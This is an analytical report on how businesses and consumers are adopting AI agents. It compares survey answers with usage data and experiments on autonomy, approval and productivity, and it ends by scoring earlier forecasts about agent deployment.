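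The rise from 31% to 59% is less certain than it looks because Stack Overflow compared a short survey with its much larger annual one, and people choose whether to answer either. The share of respondents who used no AI rose from 14% to 21%. So many developers are unlikely to have given up AI that year, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of people. Still, daily use of agents more than doubled, which is too large a change to dismiss.

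Daily use also varied between similar industries. It was 55% in fintech and 31% in banking, although both handle customers' money and can buy the same models. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations and rules slow adoption more than technology does. But fintech firms also employ a higher proportion of programmers, and Stack Overflow doesn't report how many respondents worked in each industry.

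Notion and Vercel, which sell software that includes agents, and the investor Amplify asked directly about permissions in a 2026 survey. Among teams using agents, 10% let them only read data, 65% let them write data with a person in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy (Notion, 2026). In total, 90% let agents write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Many consumers similarly want an agent to arrange a purchase but ask before paying.

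The table gives a recent figure for each stage. The figures come from very different populations, so dividing one by another doesn't give the share that moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Figure | Population | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenting | 31% pilot or use agents | Technology companies (PYMNTS) | Merges trials with regular use |
| Buying | 55.9% paid for AI | Businesses in Ramp's data, September 2026 | Covers all AI, including chatbots |
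| Running in production | 40% of large organisations and 22% of smaller ones are scaling agents | McKinsey's respondents, mid-2026 | "Scaling" is self-described |
| Acting unsupervised | 25% give agents full autonomy | Teams already using agents (Notion) | Leaves out teams without agents |

### How builders limit their agents

Surveys of buyers rarely explain why firms limit their agents, but the people who build the agents can explain this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover 86 systems that practitioners described as in production or in a pilot, so even this study combines the two stages. Of the teams interviewed, 14 had agents in production and six were running pilots.

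In the survey's best-known result, 68% of the agents took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Every survey question was optional, and these figures come from 60 answers.

An agent may take few steps because its task is short or because the firm restricts it. An agent that looks up an order, checks the returns policy and drafts a reply for a person to read has finished its task in three steps. But the interviews suggest that many of the limits were deliberate. Teams said they capped the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs were slow. Research prototypes in the same survey took considerably more steps than deployed agents.

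Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One team built an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent completes each step on its own but can't skip or add steps.

Short runs also limit how far errors build up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. If a person checks the work every ten steps, a mistake wastes at most ten steps. Without those checks, the agent would need to get about 99.8% of steps right to finish all 50 without a mistake 90% of the time.

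Outside coding, the interviewed teams also found it hard to tell whether an agent had succeeded. An insurer may learn about a bad decision only when it loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. Only 31 practitioners answered a question about evaluation, and 74% of them relied on people to check the agent's output.

Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. The agent maintains computer infrastructure, and the team confined it to a sandbox isolated from live systems, where automated tests check its work. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, but an engineer makes the changes.

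Five teams said that connecting an agent to older software, with its own security and compliance rules, limited what the agent could do or where they could deploy it. Better models don't necessarily solve this, and one team had to keep running old models because newer ones broke its agent's workflow.

Most of these firms were under little pressure to remove people for the sake of speed. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewees said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the job to a colleague. Delay therefore matters much less here than in Branwen's example of trading. But 72% of practitioners said they had built their agent partly to reduce the hours people spend on tasks. Checking also takes hours, so firms will have more reason to check less as agents do more.

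Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through social media and through a summit, a meetup and an online course about agents. For the interviews, they started with their own professional contacts. Firms that tried an agent and abandoned it hardly appear, so the study can't show how many firms want agents. Among practitioners who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred agents, but this figure has the same problem because these people had already chosen to build one.

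The sample is more useful for understanding the limits on agents. If even enthusiasts at AI events limit their agents to short runs, more cautious firms probably do too. The study's corporate funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which sell AI products, but the finding that most agents are simple and closely watched does little to promote those products. The study's age is a bigger concern, because models have improved a lot since November 2025.

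### Do firms want more autonomy?

Firms may limit autonomy because they don't want independent agents, or because they want them but face practical obstacles. The reason seems to differ between firms that have no agents and firms that already run them.

Firms without AI mostly say they don't need it. About half of UK businesses in DSIT's survey didn't see AI as relevant, and 40% of Canadian businesses said the same in 2026. In the New York region, about half of the firms that hadn't adopted AI said it didn't suit their work, and roughly a quarter said it wasn't good enough yet. More than a third worried about privacy or security, and a similar share worried about accuracy.

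These answers concern AI in general, so they may understate the demand for agents. A roofer who thinks of AI as something that writes essays could reasonably call it irrelevant, but might still want an agent that chases unpaid invoices. But forecasters shouldn't assume that a firm that has never looked for a use for AI is waiting for more reliable agents.

The evidence that obstacles matter is better for firms that already run agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 29 practitioners ranked the challenges of developing agents. Technical performance, which includes reliability, came first for 38% of them, compliance and user trust for 17%, and governance for 3%. In the UK survey, 32% of businesses faced significant barriers to implementing agentic AI, compared with 18% for AI that processes or writes text.

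In a survey reported by Microsoft (2026), 300 technical experts rated their confidence in agents across 101 tasks. The average was 64 out of 100, and scores were highest for predictable, repetitive work. Microsoft sells agents and describes the respondents as "building this frontier", so confidence at other firms is probably lower.

Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle. New York firms without AI rarely cited it, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered running costs negligible compared with the salaries of doctors and senior engineers. Cost may matter more as agents do more work. TechRadar's *Well it's about time* reports that operating costs had constrained 20% of organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey.

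The pattern across tasks also suggests that obstacles hold firms back, since managers who simply liked being in charge would insist on approval everywhere. The team that gave its agent the most freedom had a sandbox and automated tests, and developers are among the people most willing to let agents run. However, the evidence comes mostly from engineers, who may be quicker to name an engineering problem than to say that their managers want the final word.

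Some firms also have good reasons to keep a person involved even if agents become very reliable. Pan and colleagues found that agents mostly help experts, such as nurses and engineers, who make the final decision. They suggest that firms could keep human oversight as a deliberate design choice. Drexler similarly argues that people will keep making strategic decisions themselves because they lose little by doing so. But approving a routine insurance request is hardly a strategic decision, and an insurer with a reliable agent might well drop that check while still setting the agent's rules.

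Two firms that equally want agents to work autonomously could reach that point a decade apart, because the timing also depends on what obstacles they face. A better model could fix a reliability problem within months, but replacing a hospital's record system, or settling who pays when an agent wrongly denies treatment, could take years.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct test would track the same agents as they improve. Suppose a retailer's agent proposes refunds and staff approve them. Staff overturn 8% of its proposals in the first year and only 0.5% in the second. If the retailer then stops reviewing small refunds, it was probably reviewing them because the agent was unreliable. If staff still review every refund, the reason could be liability, habit or a preference for control.

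Changing who bears the losses would help to separate these obstacles. If the agent's seller agreed to cover wrong refunds and the retailer then stopped reviewing refunds, liability would have been the obstacle. Researchers could test how much integration matters by comparing new firms with established firms that have older software, where both use the same agent for the same job. The gap between fintech and banking is crude evidence of this kind.

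Evidence that firms want control for its own sake would have to come from firms that still require human approval when the agent makes fewer mistakes than their reviewers, someone else covers the losses, and their systems allow the agent to act. The evidence would be stronger if those firms paid extra for a version with approvals.

Records of firms withdrawing agents would be especially valuable, because firms publicise launches more readily than withdrawals. A company that takes its customer-service agent offline after repeated wrong answers may want to try again with a better one. If customers got correct answers and still demanded a person, greater accuracy wouldn't lead the company to restore the agent.

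## Experiments and matched comparisons

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code with chat can't separate the effect of the product from differences between people and tasks, and Perplexity's Comet data have a similar problem. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning products or settings to people. Matched comparisons partly avoid it by looking at the same person, or the same request, in two products.

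Experiments and matched comparisons make it easier to attribute a difference to the product, but they don't always measure what people want. A study can show that an agent saves time, or that people accept a new default, without showing that they would have chosen the agent.

### Algorithms that people can adjust

The classic experiments on control came before today's language models. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answers. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy, based on either their own predictions or a statistical model's. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

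Only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. On average, they moved the predictions by only 4.7 percentiles. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot. People who could adjust the model were also more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

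People chose between two options with money at stake, so their choices are evidence of a preference. However, Dietvorst and colleagues had everyone enter their own predictions for all 20 students, even those who had chosen the model. Using the model saved them no work, and saving work is the main reason to delegate. Someone who rejects a forecast they can't change might still accept an agent they can't correct if it saves them an hour.

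Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic advice to human advice. In earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people chose the algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. People also preferred another participant's predictions when they could change them, so the wish for control is not specific to algorithms.

### Approval and control with language-model agents

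No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this test by letting people either do a job themselves or hand it to a language-model agent under different approval rules. The newer studies mostly measure trust and other attitudes, and their findings partly agree with the older result.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested the effects of varying how an agent personalised its work and when it asked for approval. In one example, the agent took part in a group discussion on the user's behalf. It asked for approval before every message, only when it detected potentially sensitive information, or never. Personalisation made people more worried about privacy and less trusting, but asking only about sensitive information reduced both effects. The researchers attribute this mainly to how much control people felt they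 had.

As in the forecasting experiments, limited control was enough to make a difference. If that holds for real agents, companies may not need to choose between constant approvals and none. But the experiment measured attitudes, including stated willingness to use the agent, and people may behave differently when each approval interrupts their day.

Wheeler and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out, and people could inspect its work and step in. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded when the plan was good and people stayed involved, but that people easily lost trust when a plan only looked plausible. The experiment measured trust and performance, not whether people would have chosen to use the agent.

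It also suggests that users have a practical reason to want control, because they can fix the agent's mistakes. In forecasting, by contrast, people's adjustments often make an algorithm's predictions worse.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, while some resisted when the system started it. Personal agents such as Muse and dots can avoid some of this resistance by suggesting a task and waiting for the user to approve it.

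### The same request in a search tool and an agent

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two Perplexity products, Search and Computer. Search answers questions and cites its sources. Computer, an agent released in February 2026, can browse, write code, create documents and use other services until it finishes a job. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the study includes no competing product.

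The researchers took 100,000 people who had used both products between February 27 and May 27, 2026. They used software to turn the first message of each session into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for pairs of nearly identical messages that the same person had sent to both products. They compared 10,000 of these pairs, holding both the user and the request fixed.

The pairs may still favour Computer. Some people who sent the same message to both products were probably trying out a new product, but others may have turned to Computer after a disappointing answer from Search. The researchers also kept only pairs in which Computer went beyond finding information, for example by running code or creating a file, which leaves out requests for which the two products did much the same thing.

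Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. People also sent Computer more messages, averaging 5.3 per session compared with 2.8 for Search. The paper's summary says that Computer shifts follow-up messages towards checking and extending the work, but the shifts are small. Checking rose from 9.7% of follow-ups to 10.5%, and extending the work rose from 12.5% to 14.2%.

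Computer also paused for the user in 38% of sessions, most often to ask for approval. Users stopped Computer in 3.7% of sessions, about as often as they stopped Search, although Computer ran for much longer. The researchers interpret this as a sign of trust, but some users may simply have been doing something else. Judging by what users did next, they were at least mildly dissatisfied with 10.8% of Computer's responses and 16.6% of Search's. This suggests that people liked Computer's work more, unless many had come to it because Search had failed.

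The best-known result is an estimate that Computer cut the average time for a task by 87%, from 269 minutes with Search to 36. Both figures depend on assumptions, because nobody timed people doing the tasks. For Search, the researchers counted the actions that Computer had taken and assumed how long each would take a person, such as 5 minutes to run a command and 15 to write a new file. For Computer, they added an assumed 10 minutes of human attention to the 26 minutes of running time.

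This method can count an agent's wasted effort as time saved. If Computer runs 20 commands to find a mistake that a person would find with five, it gets credit for saving 100 minutes of work instead of 25. As a check, the researchers had a model estimate the human time from the request alone, and it gave a similar average of 227 minutes.

Ten minutes of attention also seems low for a session with five messages. If people spent an hour instead, the saving would fall to 68%, which is still large. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues calculate that Computer would remain faster unless their times for human actions were about seven times too high. But many people would never have spent four hours on the task without an agent, so the estimate is a rough measure of productivity rather than of how much time users got back.

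### Why the same person may want both

The paper also offers a simple model of how long a task must be before an agent is worth using. Instructing and checking an agent takes more effort than using a chatbot, but each step takes less, so the agent is the better choice when the number of steps exceeds

**extra time to instruct and check the agent ÷ time the agent saves per step**

Suppose an agent takes 8 more minutes to instruct and check than a chatbot but saves 2 minutes per step. The agent then saves time overall only on tasks with more than four steps. A better agent would lower this threshold, but people would still have quick questions that aren't worth delegating.

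People's behaviour fits this model. People who started using Computer went on to make about one more Search query a day than people who didn't. The researchers matched the two groups on subscription, main search topic and previous use of Search. The new Computer users may have been starting a busy project anyway, but there's no sign that they were replacing Search with Computer.

The researchers also compared what people asked each product to do, without matching the requests. This comparison comes closer to measuring preference, because people with both products chose which one to use for each job. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% of requests to Computer were for something new, such as a report or a program, compared with 26% of requests to Search. The real gap is probably smaller, because the sample again left out Computer requests that didn't lead to actions.

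The evidence that the agent drew people into new kinds of work is weaker:

- **Work outside the user's occupation:** This made up 59% of Computer requests and 50% of Search requests. But the researchers inferred each person's occupation from their most common Search topics, so Search requests were bound to match it more often. An accountant who mostly searched for medical information would count as a health worker, and asking Computer for a budget would count as leaving her field.
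- **Tasks that appeared only in Computer:** About 23% of Computer requests involved a task that was absent from the same users' Search requests. But the sample had only one Search request per user, while the list had almost 19,000 tasks, so many would be missing by chance.

### Coding agents as the default

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when Cursor, an AI code editor, made its agent the default way to generate code. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with eight that didn't, before and after the change. The new default led the organisations with Cursor to merge 39% more code changes a week, and developers didn't undo significantly more of them over the next six months.

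Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between the two groups. But eight organisations is a small comparison group, and any other improvement to Cursor at the time would also count towards the 39%. The result measures productivity after the agent became the default, whether or not developers had asked for it, so it doesn't show that they preferred it.

Undone changes are also an incomplete measure of quality. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that Cursor sped up development of open-source projects in the short term but made the projects more complex in the long term. A developer may have no reason to undo a change that works today but makes the next one harder.

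In Sarkar's data, an extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code. With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced workers accepted more suggestions. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to have the agent plan before it wrote code, so they may accept more of its code because they give better instructions.

Acceptance doesn't necessarily mean the code was good, though. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, perhaps because they asked for simpler things or were less able to spot problems.

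In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared three kinds of AI tool with different levels of autonomy, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They measured commits, the batches of changes that developers save. MIT Sloan describes the three kinds of tool, and the table shows the rise in commits as developers added each one.

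| Tools used | Total rise in commits | Rise over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% | 40% |
| Plus agents that edit code alongside the developer | 140% | 71% |
| Plus agents that take a task and work alone | 180% | 17% |

Agents that worked alongside the developer added much more than agents that worked alone. Some of this difference may come from who adopted each tool and when, since the researchers matched developers but didn't assign the tools.

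Much of the extra code also never reached users. With all three kinds of tool, releases rose by only 30%, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* finds no increase in total app use across four app marketplaces. The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks later in the process. A firm whose staff can't review all of its new code has little reason to pay for an agent that writes more on its own.

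Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when AI models improved considerably. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, on Cursor's website, that weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Complex messages rose by 68% and simple ones by 22%. Developers first used the better models for more of the same work, then moved to harder tasks after four to six weeks.

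If this delay is typical, usage data from the month after a model's release will understate its effect on demand. But Cursor describes no comparison group, so growing familiarity or changes to the editor could explain some of the rise. Users may also send more messages without delegating more work.

### An office assistant assigned at random

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran a similar test for a tool-like product, with the advantage of random assignment. The product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, summarises emails and meetings and drafts text inside office software. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 7,137 workers at 66 large firms took part, and half got Copilot for six months. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft.

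Getting access to Copilot reduced the time people spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. Among people who became regular users because they got access, the reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. People also seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but they spent just as long in meetings, even though they used Copilot most in meetings. The researchers think this is because workers can change how they handle email on their own, while changing meetings requires their colleagues to cooperate. An agent would also need that cooperation to change meetings.

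The email saving is much smaller than the 87% that Perplexity's researchers estimated for Computer, but the difference doesn't measure how much better agents are than tools. Dillon and colleagues measured all the time people spent on email, while the Perplexity study estimated times for selected tasks. Copilot also ran on much older models.

The trial also provides some evidence about preference, because firms didn't require people to use Copilot for particular tasks. Among workers who had Copilot, the share using it each week peaked at 55% and settled at about 37% in the last two months. Copilot kept about two-thirds of the users it had at its peak, while ChatGPT Agent kept less than a quarter. Convenience probably explains some of that difference, since Copilot appeared inside programs people already used for work.

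Use also varied widely between firms. Workers with access to Copilot used it in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the firm that used it least, compared with 75% at the firm that used it most. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or previous work habits did. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training and management may explain this. If so, an employer's decisions can affect use more than a worker's own preferences, even when use is optional.

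## Why survey answers and behaviour differ

Surveys and usage logs usually cover different people, which may explain any apparent disagreement between them about agents. In June 2026 Anthropic published a more direct comparison, linking about 9,700 Claude users' survey answers to how the same people used Claude.

### Survey answers linked to sessions

Anthropic (2026) launched the survey in April. Each month it invites a small random group of users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. The researchers sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June, across the chatbot, Cowork and Claude Code, and excluded people with fewer than five sessions. They calculated the share of each person's sessions that counted as automation, meaning that Claude did the task with little input from the user.

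The people who delegated most to AI were more likely to expect it to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job. Those who delegated most were also more likely to think AI was making their skills more valuable.

People who delegate a lot to AI don't seem to do it reluctantly, though Anthropic compared delegation with expectations about jobs, not with how much people want to delegate. A programmer who expects a pay rise may still want her agent to ask before deleting files.

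The sample also doesn't represent US workers. About 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and another 23% are managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% are women, and their automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. If half the respondents had been women, the average automation share would have been almost three points lower.

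A bigger problem is that people who dislike delegating to Claude can stop using it. Suppose two accountants start handing their reports to Claude. One enjoys the free time, while the other begins to fear for her job and stops using Claude. Only the first can end up in the sample, so heavy delegators will look optimistic even if delegating worried half of the people who tried it.

Enthusiasts may also delegate more to AI and expect more from it. Anthropic can't rule this out, but its results barely changed when it accounted for how long people had used Claude.ai, which it treats as a proxy for enthusiasm. This proxy is weak because a very keen user may have joined last month, and it doesn't account for people who left.

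*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), an earlier study of Claude users, found that the people whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs. The two studies' results can both be right, because someone can save a lot of time while working with Claude at every step. But together they make it hard to argue that people simply grow more comfortable with AI as they get more out of it.

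Respondents to the June survey could also describe the AI economy they hoped for in ten years. Over half expressed hopes that Anthropic classed as collaboration, and just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. At least a few must have hoped for both, since a person can want AI to file their expenses and also want to work with it on a design. The collaboration group also includes people who hoped that their careers would still matter or that new industries would appear, so its size doesn't show that over half of users prefer a tool to an agent.

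### Stated willingness and actual purchases

Researchers measure hypothetical bias by comparing the prices people name when nothing is at stake with what people offer when they have to pay, often in an auction. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 such studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which take more effort to find and compare.

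Other reviews report larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 87 studies, finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* finds that stated amounts are 3.2 times actual ones. The estimate by Schmidt and Bijmolt is probably the best guide to AI subscriptions, because it covers only private goods and services.

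Wheeler and colleagues found that the median person would pay $5 a month to automate a task. Roughly correcting for these ratios would reduce that to about $4.10 for a bias of 21%, $2.50 for a factor of two, and about $1.60 for a factor of 3.2.

Plans to buy are also unreliable. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) used surveys from the 1980s that followed households for a year. In one, 9.5% of households intended to buy a car and 5.1% did. In another, 22.6% intended to buy a personal computer and 12.1% did. Computers were then new to most homes, and Sun and Morwitz estimate that people were more likely to exaggerate their plans to buy computers than cars. They link this to a tendency to overstate demand for new, high-tech products, and the same tendency could easily apply to AI agents.

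Effort can also stop people from doing what they intend. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* puts the gap between intention and behaviour at 48% for exercise, and attributes it to people who intend to exercise but don't. Connecting an agent to several accounts is less tiring than exercise, but just as easy to put off.

However, some people who don't plan to buy something end up buying it. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, separates total purchases into two parts:

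**share who buy = (share who intend to × their purchase rate) + (share who don't intend to × their purchase rate)**

Juster found that people who don't plan to buy a product usually account for more purchases than people who plan to. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar explain in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (2000) that people without plans seldom buy, but there are often far more of them.

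In Conjointly's US survey, 32% of adults would consider a personal agent. If 20% of them and 10% of everyone else started using one within a year, 132 of every 1,000 adults would be users, 64 from the 320 who were open to the idea and 68 from the other 680. That is about 13% of adults, well below the 32% who would consider an agent, yet more than half of the users would be people who had said no or weren't sure.

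Most of this research suggests that fewer people will adopt agents than say they are willing to. It doesn't explain why people who sound wary in surveys might use agents anyway. One possible explanation is that people underreport behaviour they consider undesirable, as Sun and Morwitz note. Someone who thinks it's lazy or reckless to let AI do their shopping might tell a pollster they never would, and then do it. Nobody seems to have measured this for agents, so we can't tell whether it outweighs the tendency of people to exaggerate their willingness.

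### Whether Muse's uptake contradicts the surveys

People seem to have started using Muse after telling pollsters they didn't want an AI agent. More than 10 million people set it up in about six weeks, although only 26% of Australians in Conjointly's survey said they would consider a personal agent.

But those 10 million people are only about 3% of adults in the US and Canada, which have roughly 270 million and 33 million adults respectively. The comparison is with adults because ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse is only for people aged 18 and over.

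Australians are also the wrong comparison, because Meta launched Muse in North America. Conjointly's US figure of 32% represents about 86 million adults. Muse's set-ups, even including those in Canada, come to about 12% of that number, and many set-ups don't lead to regular use.

The survey and usage findings on sharing financial data can both be true, though they seem to conflict more sharply. Only 15% of Americans in SEON's survey would share financial information with an agent, but 15% of US adults is about 40 million people, four times as many as had set up Muse for any purpose. Muse users have been connecting it to their bank accounts through a service called Plaid. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Zuckerberg said Plaid had never seen so much activity with its connector on any other service.

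Muse's uptake is therefore compatible with the surveys but doesn't confirm them, because a launch that reaches 3% of adults fits any survey in which more than 3% are willing, whether the figure is 7% or 69%. It would be much more informative if a third of US adults came to use personal agents while Conjointly still found that only a third would consider one, since surveys would then be missing a lot of demand. If uptake stayed near 3% for years despite heavy promotion and a free product, that would suggest that saying "consider" means very little.

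### Other reasons for the gap

Even where the populations match, a survey may describe a different product from the one people can use. Three other Australian surveys from 2026 show how much the description matters:

- In a survey of 1,000 online shoppers for PayPal and the e-commerce company Commerce, 63% were interested in trying an agentic shopping tool, but only 4% wanted AI's help at the point of payment, as Tarre (2026), in *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*, reports.
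- Experian, a credit-reporting company, found that 59% of credit-active Australians would let an agent apply for a loan or credit card for them, according to Martin (2026), in *Six in ten Aussies open to AI agents applying for credit*.
- The media agency Atomic 212° found that 63% of Australians would accept a service provided only by AI if it cost less, as AdNews' *The AI brief Australians are handing brands* (2026) reports.

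| Survey | What people would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and PayPal | AI assistance at the point of payment | 4% |
| Conjointly | An agent making a purchase unchecked | 7% |
| Conjointly | Considering a personal agent | 26% |
| Experian | An agent applying for credit | 59% |
| Commerce and PayPal | Trying an agentic shopping tool | 63% |
| Atomic 212° | An AI-only service at a lower price | 63% |

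It would be odd if Australians trusted an agent to apply for a loan but not to pay for a pair of shoes. Some of the difference presumably comes from the companies' interests and from whom they surveyed. The tasks also differ, because a person can turn down a loan after applying for it, while a payment is final unless the shop gives a refund. Conjointly specified that the agent would act without checking first. OpenAI's Dots ask before they buy, so someone could refuse the agent Conjointly described and happily use Dots.

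Conjointly's question about considering an agent also seems to have left out the price, and AdNews reports that most people would think about switching to an AI-only service for a saving of 10% to 20%. Prices can change after a survey. Someone could have said no to a $100-a-month dot in October and signed up in December, when the $20 plan included one, without changing their mind about agents.

Users also differ from the general public. Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) implies that a little over half have not. If the 26% of adults who told Conjointly they would consider a personal agent were all AI users already, they would make up more than half of AI users. An AI company could then find that most of its customers are open to agents while a pollster found that only a quarter of adults are, and both would be right.

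People may also change their minds once they have used an agent. Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience, although some of that trend may come from cautious users leaving. Someone who has never used an agent has to guess how often it will make mistakes, and may guess far too high or too low. But the effect of experience may be modest for most people. In Wheeler and colleagues' study, people wanted to automate a task only slightly more if they had used AI for it.

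In other cases, somebody else decides whether a person uses AI. Suppose an employee tells a pollster she doesn't want an agent, but her work account includes one by default and her manager asks everyone to use it for weekly reports. She becomes a regular user though her preferences haven't changed. Her survey answer would still be a good guide to what she does at home, where she can ignore the agent.

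Finally, people usually start with tasks that matter less, while the survey results that get the most attention are about money. Comet's users mostly asked its agent for help with tasks such as coursework and documents. Someone can use an agent this way every day and still refuse to let it book a flight, so agent use can grow quickly before it includes anything people told pollsters they objected to.

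The meta-analysis *Generalizations on consumer innovation adoption* finds that people express more interest in complex innovations but adopt less complex ones with clearer advantages over what they already have. If AI agents follow this pattern, a survey could find more interest in an assistant that manages someone's whole life than in one that sorts receipts, even if more people end up using the receipt sorter.

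### Where answers and behaviour agree

Surveys seem better at showing where people will use AI than how much they will use it. In Anthropic's linked survey, people thought AI could do more of their work in the occupations where Claude already did more of it. But the share they reported was consistently higher than the share in the usage data, possibly because the survey reached people who use AI more than others in their occupation.

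Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, concludes from six decades of research that intentions to buy other products are also correlated with later purchases but predict them imperfectly. In tests on car and wireless phone sales, Armstrong and colleagues found that forecasts based on people's intentions were more accurate than extrapolations of past sales. Combining several such forecasts cut the error by about a third. Researchers can use the sales records of established products and services like these to correct for exaggerated intentions, but personal agents have hardly any such record yet.

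Linked surveys may also make answers look more predictive than they are. *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* reports that the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among people who had taken a survey than among similar people who hadn't. Answering the question seems to make people act more consistently with their answer. This effect could also apply to Anthropic's respondents if they answered before the sessions the researchers sampled.

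Survey answers match behaviour most closely on supervision. Many respondents want an agent to ask before it does anything important, and most teams that use agents keep a person involved. Even Claude Code's most experienced users approve some actions by hand in many sessions. They chose to use an agent, know it well and can turn approvals off, so their caution is less likely to come from fear of the unfamiliar.

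It is probably a coincidence that the even split in people's hopes also resembles how they use Claude.ai, where just over half of conversations are collaborative. The survey counts people by their hopes for the economy, while the usage data count conversations, many of them about things like recipes and homework. Researchers could make a better comparison by asking people which of their own tasks they want to hand over to AI, then checking which ones they hand over during the following month.

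## What the evidence implies for forecasts of agent deployment

Surveys and usage data are both imperfect guides to how much people will use agents, so earlier forecasts are worth checking against what happened. The best-known ones date from 2025, and several are hard to score because the forecasters didn't say exactly what they were counting.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Sam Altman wrote in a January 6, 2025 blog post called "Reflections" that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported. Newport recounts in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, soon made the more concrete prediction that ChatGPT would start "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel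 rooms.

Altman's prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong, because he wrote "may" and a few agents at one company would count as the first. A material change in companies' output is a harder condition to meet, but he didn't say how large a change or how many companies. Weil's prediction is easier to check. OpenAI released an agent for such chores on time, in July 2025, but most of its users soon stopped using it. The Information concluded that Altman had been too optimistic.

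The prediction looks more accurate for OpenAI's own engineers. Johnston and colleagues report that by January 2026 these engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. People who work among such engineers could easily overestimate how soon everyone else will want agents.

The research firm Gartner has made more specific predictions. Gartner (2025) published the first prediction in the table, Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reported the second, and The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* reported the next two. The last row is from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress.

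| Prediction | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents, up from under 5% in 2025 | 2026 | There seems to be no public count |
| Firms will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects because of rising costs and unclear value | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Agents will make at least 15% of daily work decisions autonomously | 2028 | Not yet due |
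| About a third of enterprise software will include agentic components | 2028 | Not yet due |
| The world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year | End of 2027 | Roughly on track |

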